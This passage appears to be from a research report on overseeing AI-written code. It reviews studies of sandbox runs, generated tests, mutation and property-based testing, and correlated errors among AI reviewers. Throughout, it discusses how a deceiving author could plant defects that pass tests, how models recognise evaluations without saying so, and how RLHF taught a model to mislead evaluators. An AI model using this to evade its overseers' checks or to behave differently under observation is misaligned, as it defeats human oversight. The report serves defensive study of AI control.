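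Of the behaviours *CyberDual* measured, writing a new test input was most strongly associated with catching the defect. Sonnet 5 wrote no test inputs in 60% of the reviews where it missed the defect, and in 27% of those where it caught it. All three reviewers, however, ran the project's existing test suite more often when they missed the defect. I converted these shares into approximate catch rates.

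| Reviewer | Wrote its own test input | Wrote none | Ran the project's tests | Did not run them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 92% | 73% | 81% | 87% |
| Opus 4.8 | 92% | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 95% | 74% | 85% | 94% |

These are associations, and they probably overstate how much testing helps. A reviewer who already suspects a particular line is more likely to write a test for it, and might have caught the defect without the test. The association held when the researchers controlled for differences between projects and between authors, but they could not control for suspicion. To measure how much running code helps, an experimenter would have to give the same defects to the same reviewers with and without permission to run anything. This would be possible with *CyberDual*, which keeps its defects fixed, but nobody has reported doing it.

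The existing tests may not have caused the poor results associated with them either, since a reviewer may turn to them when a change is confusing. But they probably won't help much, because the author can usually run them before submitting, and a competent deceiver won't submit a flaw that fails them. All the backdoors in Winninger's experiment passed the program's tests.

A passing test suite may also make a reviewer less careful. In one review of a commit history from xz, Sonnet 5 ran all 22 of the project's tests and about 800,000 fuzzing inputs, and everything passed. It approved the history without opening the commits that contained the defect. The changed code also appeared in a combined diff, but Sonnet 5 didn't notice the problem there. The other two reviewers caught the defect.

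A reviewer that can run code therefore still has to find the right code to run. In the long histories, in every case where the researchers could reconstruct what a successful reviewer had looked at, it had seen at least one of the planted lines. Sonnet 5 had seen none of the planted lines in 38% of its misses there, and GPT-6-Sol had seen none in 36%.

### What CyberDual counts as a catch

*CyberDual* counts a rejection as a miss if the reviewer leaves the defect in the code. This matters most for GPT-6-Sol, which rejected the change but repaired the wrong place in 79% of its misses. The two Claude models usually missed by approving the change. With GPT-6-Sol as the reviewer, an overseer who discarded every rejected change would have accepted only about 2% of the planted defects, but the change's author could fix the wrong problem and resubmit.

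We also don't know how many harmless changes these reviewers would have rejected, because the experiment did not measure false alarms. It did not check that the repaired libraries still worked either, so a reviewer could get credit for deleting a useful feature along with the defect.

Still, this evidence is closer to our question than most, because the defects were planted on purpose to get past a reviewer. Those who planted them did not see the reviewers' instructions or get a second try against the same reviewer. All the defects were memory errors, which a sanitizer detects very reliably when the code triggers them, so running code may help less with other kinds of defect.

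### People who can watch a program run

Developers who want to inspect a program while it runs often add lines that print intermediate results. *Live programming* tools automatically display each variable's value next to the code and update it after every edit. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps people judge code written by an AI assistant. Of the 17 participants, who were mostly students, eight saw live values and nine could run the code by clicking a button.

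In one task, participants had ten minutes to choose or correct one of five AI-suggested programs for finding the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text. If several pairs tied, the program was supposed to return the first alphabetically. None of the five was correct. Three people in the group without live values accepted a wrong one, and nobody in the other group did. Of those three, one never ran the code, and the other two ran only one suggestion and didn't notice the tie.

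The second task involved a table of data about dogs. Three people without live values ran out of time before they had finished judging the suggestions, and again nobody in the other group did. So all six failures were in the group without live values. But the groups were small, and in each task a split as lopsided as three of nine against none of eight would arise by chance about one time in five.

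How participants found the error is more informative. Five of the eight with live values found it by seeing in the intermediate results that several pairs had the same count. Only one person in the other group found it that way. But these errors were accidental, and the sample text happened to contain a tie, so the error was visible on the input participants were looking at. A deceiver would try to make sure the error didn't show on the demonstration input.

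Live values could make an overseer easier to deceive, because people who have them read less. In the dog task, participants with live values spent 14% of their time in the panel listing the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others. One said they "didn't look too closely in the actual code" and just watched the values. This is a sensible way to check a calculation that will run on only one set of data, but it is risky for software that strangers will use.

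### When the comments contradict the program

One of the people who accepted a wrong suggestion had relied on its comments, which falsely claimed that the code resolved ties alphabetically. In *PyINE*, St-Charles, Palmas and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conflict on a large scale. They recorded nearly a million runs of Python programs and had language models write over 500,000 variants of the programs with different comments, names, descriptions or inactive tests. The variants ran the same way as the originals, but some suggested the right answer to a reader and others a wrong one.

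They then trained a small language model to predict what a program would do. It became much better at this, but misleading comments still often led it to a wrong answer. Finally, they compared several overseers that had to decide whether each prediction was correct. The overseers did not know about this weakness.

Some overseers needed little compute. *Probes* were used to detect signs of error in the model's internal activity, and trained classifiers to detect them in the text. Both could do well on ordinary programs, but when the comments were misleading, in some settings they did worse than chance and tended to rate wrong predictions above correct ones. Training on more misleading examples helped only a little.

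Language models that acted as judges or questioned the predictor in a short debate performed more evenly across the different kinds of program. But they could require at least as much computation as the model they were checking. Their scores also tended to cluster at a few values, which made it hard to choose a threshold with a low false-alarm rate.

Misleading comments are a problem for the policy in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, where a cheap reviewer decides the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a better check. If the comments make the cheap reviewer confident in a wrong answer, it never sends on the cases that most need the better check. The model in *PyINE* was not trying to deceive anyone, but a deceiver could easily write misleading comments.

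In this experiment, running the program settles the dispute, which is about what the program does on a given input. The researchers graded every answer against the recorded runs. An overseer who can run the code therefore doesn't need to estimate from text what a particular run would show. The overseer still has to judge which inputs matter and whether the result is what the user wanted.

### Behaviour that changes under observation

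All of this assumes that the program will behave later as it does in the sandbox. Some malware is written to behave differently when it detects that it is being analysed. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran more than 180,000 Windows programs, most of them malware. More than 40% of the malware samples collected in 2020 used at least one technique to evade analysis, up from about 30% in 2016.

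These figures cover all documented measures, including some that only make an analyst's work harder, so fewer samples may have behaved well in a sandbox than they suggest. The researchers could not count undocumented measures, however. They also found that ordinary software often contains some of the same features for legitimate reasons, so these features do not prove bad intent.

Results from a sandbox may not carry over to real computers, even without deliberate evasion. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports that detectors trained on sandbox recordings did far worse on real users' computers. Training them on data from real computers helped, but their performance was still well below the results of earlier evaluations.

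AI models can recognise tests too. This matters if the software under review contains a model, or if an overseer tries out a coding agent in a sandbox before trusting it with real work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two versions of Claude. When asked after a conversation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

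An overseer who only reads what a model writes can therefore underestimate how often the model recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments, but treats this as a lower bound because models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says its more recent models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, show significant awareness of being evaluated and do not always express it.

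Looking inside the model does not yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They could therefore tell, for each question, whether the model had recognised a test. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably distinguish the questions it had recognised as tests from those it had not.

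According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. In one study of models with public weights, adding or removing statements about being tested had little effect on the answers. In another, recognising a test made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse harmful requests more often, which makes a model look safer in tests than it is in use.

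### What remains of a clean run

If some sabotage stays inactive whenever somebody is watching, a clean sandbox run is weaker evidence that the code is safe, but a bad result is just as convincing as before because the program really did it. For example, if one change in a thousand is sabotaged and a run would expose 90% of the planted defects, a clean run lowers the chance of sabotage to about one in 10,000. If 40% of the defects stay inactive when watched, the run exposes only 54% of them, and the chance after a clean run is about one in 2,200. More runs in the same sandbox would not expose the inactive defects.

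Running the code in a different environment might reveal behavior that did not appear in the first. Maffia and colleagues note that analysts often run suspected malware in several environments and compare what it does. Harmless programs also adapt to the machine they are on, so a difference is a reason to investigate, not proof of sabotage. The overseer can also keep watching once the software is in use and has to do its real work, which is how Freund discovered the xz backdoor.

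## Writing new tests

Running a program shows what it does. A *test* also states what the program should do, so that a computer can compare the two. Here is the table calculation from the seating program, rewritten as a function:

```
def tables_needed(guests):
    return guests // 10
```

An overseer who runs `print(tables_needed(25))` sees a 2 and has to notice that this leaves five guests without a seat. A test puts the expected answer in writing:

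```
assert tables_needed(25) == 3
```

An `assert` stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false. Here the statement is false, so the test fails, and it will fail on every later version with the same mistake, even if no one is looking for it.

### The oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into four parts: the input, the program, the program's output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The first three are usually easy to set up, but the oracle is harder because the knowledge that 25 guests need three tables has to come from outside the program. Software testers call this the *oracle problem*. Sometimes nobody has a definite answer, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that two engineers may disagree about what the same program should do.

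An overseer can sometimes test a program without knowing the exact answer. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names two partial solutions. *Differential testing* runs two programs that should agree, such as an old and a new version, and reports any difference. *Metamorphic testing* compares one program's answers on related inputs. For example, adding a guest should never reduce the number of tables. The faulty function passes that test, so a partial oracle can miss an error that the exact answer would reveal.

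### Tests written by the author

Authors often submit tests with their code. Whoever wrote the seating function might add `assert tables_needed(25) == 2`, copying the number from the program's output. That test passes even if 2 is the wrong answer. An honest author who misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding in the tests, and a deceiver can leave out any test that would expose the planted defect.

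Many of the test files that coding agents write contain few real tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,000 attempts to resolve 500 software issues, made by six models from late 2025. In the agents' test files, statements that printed a value outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough tests to compare. On issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four such statements for every assertion. Printing values helps an agent while it works, but an overseer who reruns the file still has to know what the values should be.

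New tests are also a weak sign of code quality. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 72% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 98% and solved 63%. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 27 issues it had previously failed but failed 27 it had previously solved, so its total stayed at 359.

A *failing* test from the author is much more informative, as the Django patch shows. The agent's guard checked whether the filter's setting was in `(True, False)`, so it accepted the number 1.

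```
1 in (True, False)     # True, because Python treats 1 as equal to True
isinstance(1, bool)    # False, because 1 is a number
```

The agent used the first kind of check where it needed the second, but the test it wrote, which Guo and colleagues reproduce, correctly expects an error when the filter is set to 1. That test would have failed on the agent's own patch. The agent tried to run it, but the test command found no tests, and the agent submitted the patch anyway. An overseer who ran the test properly would have caught the defect. An honest author's tests are therefore worth running, though a deceiver would have made sure they passed.

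### Six weak reviewers

The Django patch is one of 411 attempts by three coding agents that Guo and colleagues collected to find out when a weak reviewer can judge a stronger agent's work. They labelled each attempt by running the project's official tests, which the agents never saw. All the defects were accidental. In 198 of the attempts, the agent submitted either a correct patch or no change. The main comparison therefore uses the 154 attempts by GPT-5.4. The researchers used 32 of these to design the study and held back 122 for the final evaluation.

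The reviewers were six smaller or older models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. Each voted five times on every patch, and the majority decided. The researchers kept the same reviewers and changed the evidence.

Reviewers who saw only the patch accepted nearly everything. On the 32 design cases, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective patches and rejected almost none of the acceptable ones. The researchers then gave it organised evidence that matched the changes with the issue's requirements and listed possible omissions, but nothing was checked. With this evidence, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

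The table shows the results for the 122 held-out cases, 90 of them defective.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, organised evidence | False alarms, organised evidence | Catch rate, official test results | False alarms, official test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
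| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With organised evidence, no reviewer's catch rate was more than ten percentage points above its false-alarm rate. The reviewers differed mainly in how readily they rejected patches, and hardly at all in how well they told good patches from bad ones. When they were given the official test results, five of the six improved on both measures, and two judged all 122 cases correctly. Larger reviewers were not consistently better.

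Some of the remaining errors were simple misreadings. In a follow-up on the Qwen 2.5 models, the researchers examined 198 votes against correct patches. In 173 of them, the model's explanation contradicted the evidence it cited, typically by claiming that the tests had failed while quoting a line showing they had passed. When a test result settles the question, an ordinary program should act on it without asking a small model to interpret it.

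A correct hint also helped the reviewers. The researchers deleted part of the logic from each of 15 correct patches. With organised evidence, Llama caught 7% of these and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. Once told what was missing, both caught all 15. Even the weakest reviewer could recognise an omission after being told about it, so the difficulty lies in finding it.

### Why the official tests give an upper bound

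Guo and colleagues treat the results with official tests as an upper bound, because an overseer doesn't have those tests when a new change arrives. They also used those tests to decide which patches counted as defective, so a reviewer who saw the test results only had to read them correctly to identify the defective patches.

Even the official tests might miss a planted defect. They check that the requested behaviour works and that certain older behaviour still does. A competent deceiver would submit a patch that passes them all, and this study would have labelled it acceptable.

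### Replacing the official tests

Guo and colleagues then tried to produce decisive checks automatically, using a procedure with four steps.

1. Reject the submission if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if static analysis finds an error that the patch caused, such as a name that nothing defines. Errors that were already there don't count, because counting them would have rejected two correct patches in the design set.
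3. Ask a model to write a test from the issue and the patch, and run it on the old code. Discard the test unless it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code, and accept the patch if the test passes or reject it if the test fails.
4. Send everything still undecided to Llama, which can answer "uncertain".

The *fail-before-the-patch rule* in step 3 removes tests that don't check what the issue asked for. Suppose a patch is meant to repair the seating function. A test with 30 guests already passes on the faulty code, so it can't show whether the patch repaired anything. A test with 25 guests fails on the faulty code and should pass on the repaired code. Applying the rule requires only a copy of the old code, not a formal specification.

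On 121 held-out cases (one could not be scored), the procedure decided 89% of the submissions, with a catch rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 66%. On 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the catch rate was 80% and the false-alarm rate was 67%.

This is a poor result. About 15 of the defective submissions were empty, and rejecting those takes no skill. The procedure caught roughly 72% of the rest, barely more than its false-alarm rate. A third of its decisions were wrong, whereas an overseer who rejected all 121 submissions would have been wrong only about the 32 acceptable ones, or 26%.

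The main problem was a shortage of usable checks. The first three steps decided only 36 cases, and the other 85 went to Llama, which produced 19 of the 21 false alarms. Some of the generated tests were also wrong. One was too lenient and passed a patch that the official tests rejected, and another was so strict that the project's own solution failed it.

Other attempts to generate tests from issues have had similar trouble. *REAgent* (2026) counts a set of tests as correct if those for the bug fail before the official fix and pass after it, and those for existing behaviour always pass. On average, 23% to 46% of its tests were correct, compared with 13% for a model that wrote tests without further guidance.

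### How much a pass or a failure tells the overseer

Patches that failed a generated test were defective 82% of the time, but patches that passed were acceptable only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failed test can support rejecting a patch, but that a single pass cannot establish that the patch is correct.

That advice is sensible, but the two percentages overstate how informative failures were. About 74 of the 106 non-empty patches were defective, so an overseer who judged them by flipping a coin would have been right about 70% of the time when rejecting and about 30% of the time when accepting.

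A better measure is how much each result changes the odds that a patch is defective. Guo and colleagues don't calculate this, so the figures below are rough approximations based on their published rates.

- Before the test: 74 ÷ 32 ≈ 2.3
- After a failure: 0.82 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 4.6
- After a pass: 0.70 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2.3

A failure about doubled the odds of a defect, and a pass left them almost unchanged.

These estimates rest on about 21 test results. The only whole numbers that fit the published rates are 11 failures, nine of them on defective patches, and 10 passes, three of them on acceptable patches. With so few cases, the true effect of a failure could range from halving the odds to multiplying them by eight.

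The 21 patches with a usable test included 16 defective ones, a slightly higher share than in the whole set. With those 21 as the baseline, a failed test multiplied the odds of a defect by about 1.4, and a passed test divided them by about the same amount. A single generated test was weak evidence with either baseline.

### Tests that the old code passes

The fail-before-the-patch rule checks whether a change does what somebody asked for. To find out whether the change also broke something, an overseer needs tests that pass before the patch and fail after it.

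| Old code | New code | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The change delivers the tested behaviour |
| Fails | Fails | The behaviour is still missing, or the test demands too much |
| Passes | Fails | The change altered existing behaviour, perhaps on purpose |
| Passes | Passes | The tested behaviour is the same as before |

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the third pattern in risky changes. A language model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the author intended, and lists ways the work could go wrong. For each risk, it writes a faulty version of the old code and a test that tells the two versions apart. The system then runs those tests on the actual change. It found at least one test with the third pattern for 7.9% of the changes it tested, compared with 1.6% to 3.6%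 for methods that wrote tests without looking at the change.

Most of these tests had detected an intended change or were faulty. After filtering them, the team contacted engineers about 41 changes and confirmed eight bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The false alarms did little harm because the engineers didn't have to read test code. They read a description of how the behaviour had changed and said whether they had expected it, which took a few minutes at most. We don't know how many bugs the system missed.

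These bugs were accidental, and the method relies on that because it solves the oracle problem by asking the change's author. A deceiver would say the new behaviour was intended. An overseer who doesn't trust the author has to ask somebody else, such as the person who requested the change.

One of Meta's filtering rules would be useful even against a deceiver. If an author says that a change only reorganises the code, the system treats any difference in behaviour as suspicious, which lets the overseer test the author's description.

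### Mutation testing

An overseer needs to know how good a set of tests is. *Etna* (2026) notes that higher coverage does not always lead to better bug finding. *Mutation testing* measures the tests directly. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

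The correct version of the seating function returns `(guests + 9) // 10`, and a mutant has an 8 in place of the 9. With 25 guests, both versions return 3, so a test with 25 guests doesn't kill the mutant. With 21 guests, the correct version returns 3 and the mutant returns 2. The mutant's survival reveals a gap in the tests, which the overseer can fill by adding a test with 21 guests. Some mutants, such as one that returns `(9 + guests) // 10`, survive every test because they behave exactly like the original.

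Mutation testing can also expose tests that look strict but can't fail. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examines tests whose expected values change with the fault. For example, a test might read the number of seats per table from the program's own settings. If somebody changes the setting from 10 to 12, the expected answer changes too, and the test still passes. In one module, the same 13 tests killed 21 mutants instead of 12 once their expected values were specified independently. An overseer reading an author's tests should therefore check where the expected values come from.

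Tests with a high mutation score won't necessarily catch sabotage. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) finds Claude's tests no weaker than human-written ones, but it cites earlier research in which mutation scores were only weakly related to how well test suites of the same size detected real faults. Most mutants are also mechanical edits, which resemble typos more than carefully chosen flaws.

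### Property-based testing

The tests so far each use one input that somebody thought of. In *property-based testing*, the overseer writes a statement that should hold for every input, and a program searches for an input that breaks it. For the seating function, the statement could be that the tables have enough seats:

```
tables_needed(guests) * 10 >= guests
```

The original function fails as soon as the program tries a number that isn't a multiple of ten. But a function that always returned a million tables would pass for any realistic party, so the overseer also needs a statement that every table is needed.

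Language models can now write such tests for large amounts of code. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), the models' tests covered at most 21% of the properties in the documentation tested. For *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. The researchers excluded the fifth that a model had rated lowest, read 50 of the rest, and judged 56% of those valid. Of the 21 reports that the model rated highest, 18 were valid. One described a function in the numerical library NumPy that should never return a negative number but sometimes did, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

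The bugs were accidental, and the agent looked for properties in the documentation, in comments and in how other code used each function. These sources are reasonable for honest code, but a deceiver would write the documentation and comments too. Even with honest authors, the agent sometimes got the expected behaviour wrong. For example, it reported that an Easter date function returned days other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function supports more than one calendar.

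Property-based tests may add little where good tests already exist. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* compares them with existing hand-written tests in four modules of one program. The property-based tests killed only three of 366 mutants that the hand-written tests had missed. Their main benefit was saving work, since each one killed, on average, between six and 33 times as many mutants as a hand-written test.

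Property-based tests have another advantage against a deceiver, who can't know which inputs the testing program will generate. This helps catch flaws that many inputs expose, but it helps much less with flaws that only rare inputs trigger.

### Tests as questions for people

Tests can also help a person who finds the code hard to judge. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for the elements that two lists share. The user doesn't specify whether an item that appears twice in both lists should appear twice in the answer. A test with repeated items makes the user decide, without having to read any code.

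Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Each participant worked on three small problems, using a different assistant for each, and had to say which of the AI-written solutions, if any, was correct. One assistant showed five solutions. The other two first asked the participant about two AI-written tests, then removed the solutions that were inconsistent with the answers.

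| What participants did | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Judged five solutions with no tests supplied | 40% |
| Said whether each test should pass, then judged the rest | 84% |
| Gave the expected output for each test, then judged the rest | 64% |

Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. Participants who answered questions about tests also reported less mental effort and took no longer. But the assistants had already removed one or two wrong solutions, so the figures don't measure how much better people became at judging the rest.

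The method works best with tests that some solutions pass and others fail. It scores each test by dividing the number of solutions in the smaller group by the number in the larger. If two solutions pass and three fail, the score is 2/3, and either answer from the user eliminates at least two solutions. A test that every solution passes scores 0. An overseer with only one submission to judge would first need other versions to compare it with.

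People can be unreliable oracles too. In one test, the correct output was the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone shown the correct answer, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. A wrong answer like this rules out every correct solution. Fakhoury and colleagues also warn that people might have agreed with a test that showed a 3. If so, an overseer who approves expected values proposed by the code's author could approve the author's mistake or sabotage.

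### Authors who adapt to the tests

The defects in Fakhoury and colleagues' study were ordinary mistakes by GPT-3.5. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to studying an author that adapts to its evaluators. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each AI-written program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers trained a model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

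The students approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before this training and 47.9% after it, even though they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterwards. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for passing all of a problem's tests (34 on average), its wrong programs misled people far less often.

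The size of this effect is in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of the code and experiments, argues that major bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. The reviewers corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that rewarding a model for human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people. Until someone fixes the bugs and repeats the programming experiment, its figures are best read as a warning about short, predictable tests.

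The evidence is even thinner for deliberately planted defects. *CyberDual*'s reviewers caught more of them when they wrote their own test inputs, but those defects were memory errors, which a sanitizer can recognise, so the reviewers didn't face the oracle problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) describes Code Defenders, a game in which attackers plant faults in a program and defenders write tests to catch them. The game could be a good basis for an experiment, but the defenders can see where each fault is, which a real overseer can't.

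None of these experiments compared how many planted defects the same overseer catches with and without writing tests, so we don't know how much writing tests helps against a deceiver. The fail-before-the-patch rule could make things worse if an overseer relied on it alone. For example, "No customer can open another customer's invoice" is usually true before a change, so a test of it passes on the old code and is discarded under the rule. An overseer worried about sabotage should keep such tests and check whether the new code fails any of them.

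The overseer could also write the tests before seeing the change and keep them secret, so that the author can't tailor the code to them. This may make the tests worse. Guo and colleagues found that tests written without seeing the patch did worse on their design cases, and they found no test that favoured the agent's patch over the official solution. But those agents were honest, and a deceiver would have reason to submit a patch that steers the test writer away from the flaw.

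## Second opinions, critiques and debates

An overseer who can't think of the right test can still ask for another opinion on the change, for example from a second reviewer who works alone or from a model that argues against the author while the overseer listens. This helps most when the reviewer or model misses different defects from the overseer and isn't trying to hide any.

### How much two reviewers should miss together

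Suppose reviewer A misses a share *q*A of the defects and reviewer B misses a share *q*B. Their errors are independent if knowing that A missed a defect doesn't change the chance that B missed it too. In that case, the share of defects that both miss is *q*A × *q*B.

*CyberDual*, the contest in which AI reviewers tried to repair planted memory errors, makes it possible to check this, because every reviewer received the same defects. Sonnet 5 missed 14.3% of them and GPT-6-Sol missed 9.2%. With independent errors, the share missed by both would be

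0.143 × 0.092 ≈ 1.3%.

But GPT-6-Sol caught only 69% of the defects that Sonnet 5 had missed, which leaves

0.143 × 0.31 ≈ 4.4%.

That is about 48 of the 1,088 defects instead of 14. The calculation assumes that the overseer applies both reviewers' repairs.

Adding GPT-6-Sol as a second reviewer to Sonnet 5 still removed more than two thirds of the misses. Adding Sonnet 5 to GPT-6-Sol would have removed about half, lowering the miss rate from 9.2% to 4.4%.

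A correction term accounts for the gap between the two results:

P(both miss) = *q*A*q*B + *φ* √[*q*A(1 − *q*A) *q*B(1 − *q*B)].

The correlation *φ* is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same defects. For Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol, it is about 0.3.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even when the reviewers have nothing in common, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half the defects are so easy that nobody misses them, and two reviewers each independently miss 20% of the other half. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all defects. Both miss the same defect in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% of cases, twice the 1% that multiplying their overall miss rates would give.

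Some of this happened in *CyberDual*, where both reviewers did worse on long commit histories than on single commits. Calculating the product separately for each kind of review and adding up the results gives about 2.1%, so differences between the kinds of review explain roughly a quarter of the excess over 1.3%. The rest must come from harder defects within each kind or from weaknesses that the two models share.

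How much a reviewer adds also depends on the work. For single commits whose author had seen the project's own solution, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 missed mostly the same defects, with an agreement of 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In the long histories, agreement was at most 0.24 for any pair of reviewers, so even a second model from the same company caught some defects the first had missed. Still, 28 defects were missed by all three reviewers, compared with the fewer than two expected if their errors had been independent.

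### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem long before AI reviewers existed. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the finished system runs every version and uses the majority output. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished.

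On a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, that angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

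Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, a second opinion would help an overseer less after the tests have passed, because the defects still in the code would be disproportionately those that several people overlook.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages from five agent systems. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many of the agents had made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

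Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 tests by itself. The worst groups of three failed 419 tests, because voting cannot remove a mistake that two members share.

These experiments concern program authors, not reviewers, and all the faults were accidental. They also show a limit of differential testing, which can't detect a mistake that both programs share. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds the same pattern across 224 problems and twelve models. Programs from different models varied more than programs from one model, but they still failed on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

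### Blind spots that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

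Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that shared errors may become more common as models improve. Using models from two companies doesn't guarantee independent opinions. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

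Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Similarly, a code reviewer can miss an error when it shares the author's misunderstanding. A reviewer that also overlooks that Python treats 1 as equal to true will find nothing wrong with the Django patch.

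The evidence closest to security review comes from SecPRBench, the set of 265 real changes with accidental flaws. Yang and colleagues counted the flaws that different groups of models found between them. The last column multiplies the models' individual miss rates, which assumes that the models miss flaws independently.

| Reviewers | Flaws that all of them missed | Expected if errors were independent |
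|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 58 | 58 |
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 | 27 | 3.5 |
| Those three and Opus 5.5 | 24 | 0.9 |
| All eight models | 23 | 0.05 |

Adding two more strong reviewers halved the number of missed flaws, but adding another five models caught only four more. No model found the remaining 23, even though at least four models reported findings on nearly all of the changes that contained them. An overseer would have seen several reviewers raise concerns, but none identify the known flaw.

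Yang and colleagues cannot say why the models missed the same flaws. The flaws may be hard to find, the models may have learned from similar data, or the model that graded their reports may have been too strict about some of the flaws. The same model graded all eight, so a grading error would look like a shared blind spot.

A different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models that reason before they answer with two *decision models*, which only assign a probability to each permitted answer. Both kinds graded essays, chatbot replies and other text against a list of criteria. Where one decision model, Jev, was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

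Sending Jev's less confident verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, and reaching that figure required choosing the confidence threshold with hindsight. Some of these errors may be disagreements about how strictly to grade, since the people who supplied the correct answers may have followed unstated conventions. Still, the result suggests that even if a cheap reviewer sent its confident mistakes to a second reviewer, the second would repeat most of them.

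### Asking a different model

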